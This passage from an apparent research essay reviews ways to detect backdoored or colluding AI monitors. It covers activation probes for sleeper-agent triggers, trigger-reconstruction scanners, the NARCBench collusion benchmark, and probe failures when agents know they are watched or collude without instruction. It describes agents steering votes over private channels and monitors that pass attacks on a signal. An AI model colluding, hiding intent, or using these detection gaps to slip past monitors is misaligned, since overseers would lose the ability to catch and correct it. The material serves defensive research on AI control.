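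The scores separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.99. The later year barely changed the scores when the question had nothing to do with code, so the detector seemed to track whether the model was about to misbehave, not just whether the trigger was present. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, so the difference was prominent enough to find by luck. Anthropic suspects that the difference may be so prominent because of how its researchers inserted the behaviour, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would show anything similar.

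Other methods search for the trigger itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner from Microsoft flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies more than a fixed output, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. A backdoor that silences a monitor might be harder to find than one that produces a fixed output, because the monitor also gives harmless work a low suspicion score.

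Recognising a trigger and acting on it can be separate processes inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still considers probes valuable for detecting sleeper agents, despite objections that they may reveal little about what causes a model's behaviour.

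### Looking for collusion in activations

The indistinguishability argument concerns only verdicts, so examining the monitors' activations offers a way around it. Two monitors that give the same verdict for different reasons may have different activations.

Rose and colleagues tested this on groups of models. In the main part of their benchmark, NARCBench, four agents discuss a case and vote. In half of the 100 runs, two of them have instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. A linear probe gives each agent a suspicion score, and the researchers combine the four scores in several ways, none of which was best in every setting. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits a group with exactly two colluders.

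All four models tested reached an AUROC of 1.00 on this task. On a separate task with hidden messages, the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet read the transcripts of that second task, along with some examples from the probes' training data, and caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

The results were much weaker in unfamiliar kinds of scenario, where the best method caught 38 per cent of colluding runs at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. That false alarm rate is uncertain because those scenarios included only 36 honest runs. A detector with no false alarms in 36 runs could still have an underlying false alarm rate of about 8 per cent.

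Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on agents that approved each other's unchecked work without being told to collude. The AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. Of 229 rounds with such approvals, only two contained an explicit statement of collusion in the agents' justifications or private notes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports that its own probe performed at chance on episodes of this kind, while a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89. The word counts included the messages between the agents, where the agents colluded openly, so the two papers may have examined different text.

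The same paper shows how misleading a perfect score can be. It added agents that received the instruction to collude and refused.

| What the detector had to separate | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with and without instructed colluders | 1.00 | Rose and colleagues |
| Colluders from refusers, NARCBench method | 0.46 | *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* |
| Colluders from refusers, probe trained with refusers as negatives | 1.00 | Same |
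| The same, with the instruction removed from the text | 0.61 | Same |
| The same, probe trained on agents' free choices | 0.73 | Same |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into them from honestly trained ones | 0.995 | Same |

The drop from 1.00 to 0.61 shows that the probe relied mostly on the instruction. A monitor that colludes on a signal may never have received such an instruction. The last row is closer to that case, because no prompt mentioned collusion and the goal existed only in the model's weights. But at a threshold meant to give 1 per cent false alarms, the probe flagged 21 to 28 per cent of the honest runs, along with every run with a collusive goal. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms in that experiment, but it flagged only 14 per cent of the runs with a collusive goal.

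The probe also caught fewer collusion attempts when the researchers told the agents that someone was reading their activations. The share caught fell from 87 to 71 per cent, and to 55 per cent when the researchers also told the colluders to evade detection. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Agents trained to evade the probe could be a harder test, but these experiments did not include any.

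The company would have to run such a probe while the monitor reads real transcripts. In Anthropic's experiments, the detector rated coding prompts without the trigger as harmless as any others. A probe run only while the monitor reads planted transcripts might similarly find nothing, because those transcripts lack the signal.

On a large volume of traffic, a probe with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise more flags than people could read. The company could first have a weaker trusted monitor pick out suspicious-looking transcripts, and run the probe only on those. If the monitor picked out 2,000, the probe would raise about 20 false alarms, which people could easily read.

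Suppose the trusted monitor notices half of the real attacks that the main monitor deliberately passes. In the committee experiments, the probe trained on free choices caught 45 per cent of collusion attempts at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. If it did as well on real attacks and the two checks failed independently, the company would catch about 22 per cent of these attacks and have a 53 per cent chance of catching at least one of three. Both figures would be lower if some real attacks were too hard for a weaker monitor to understand.
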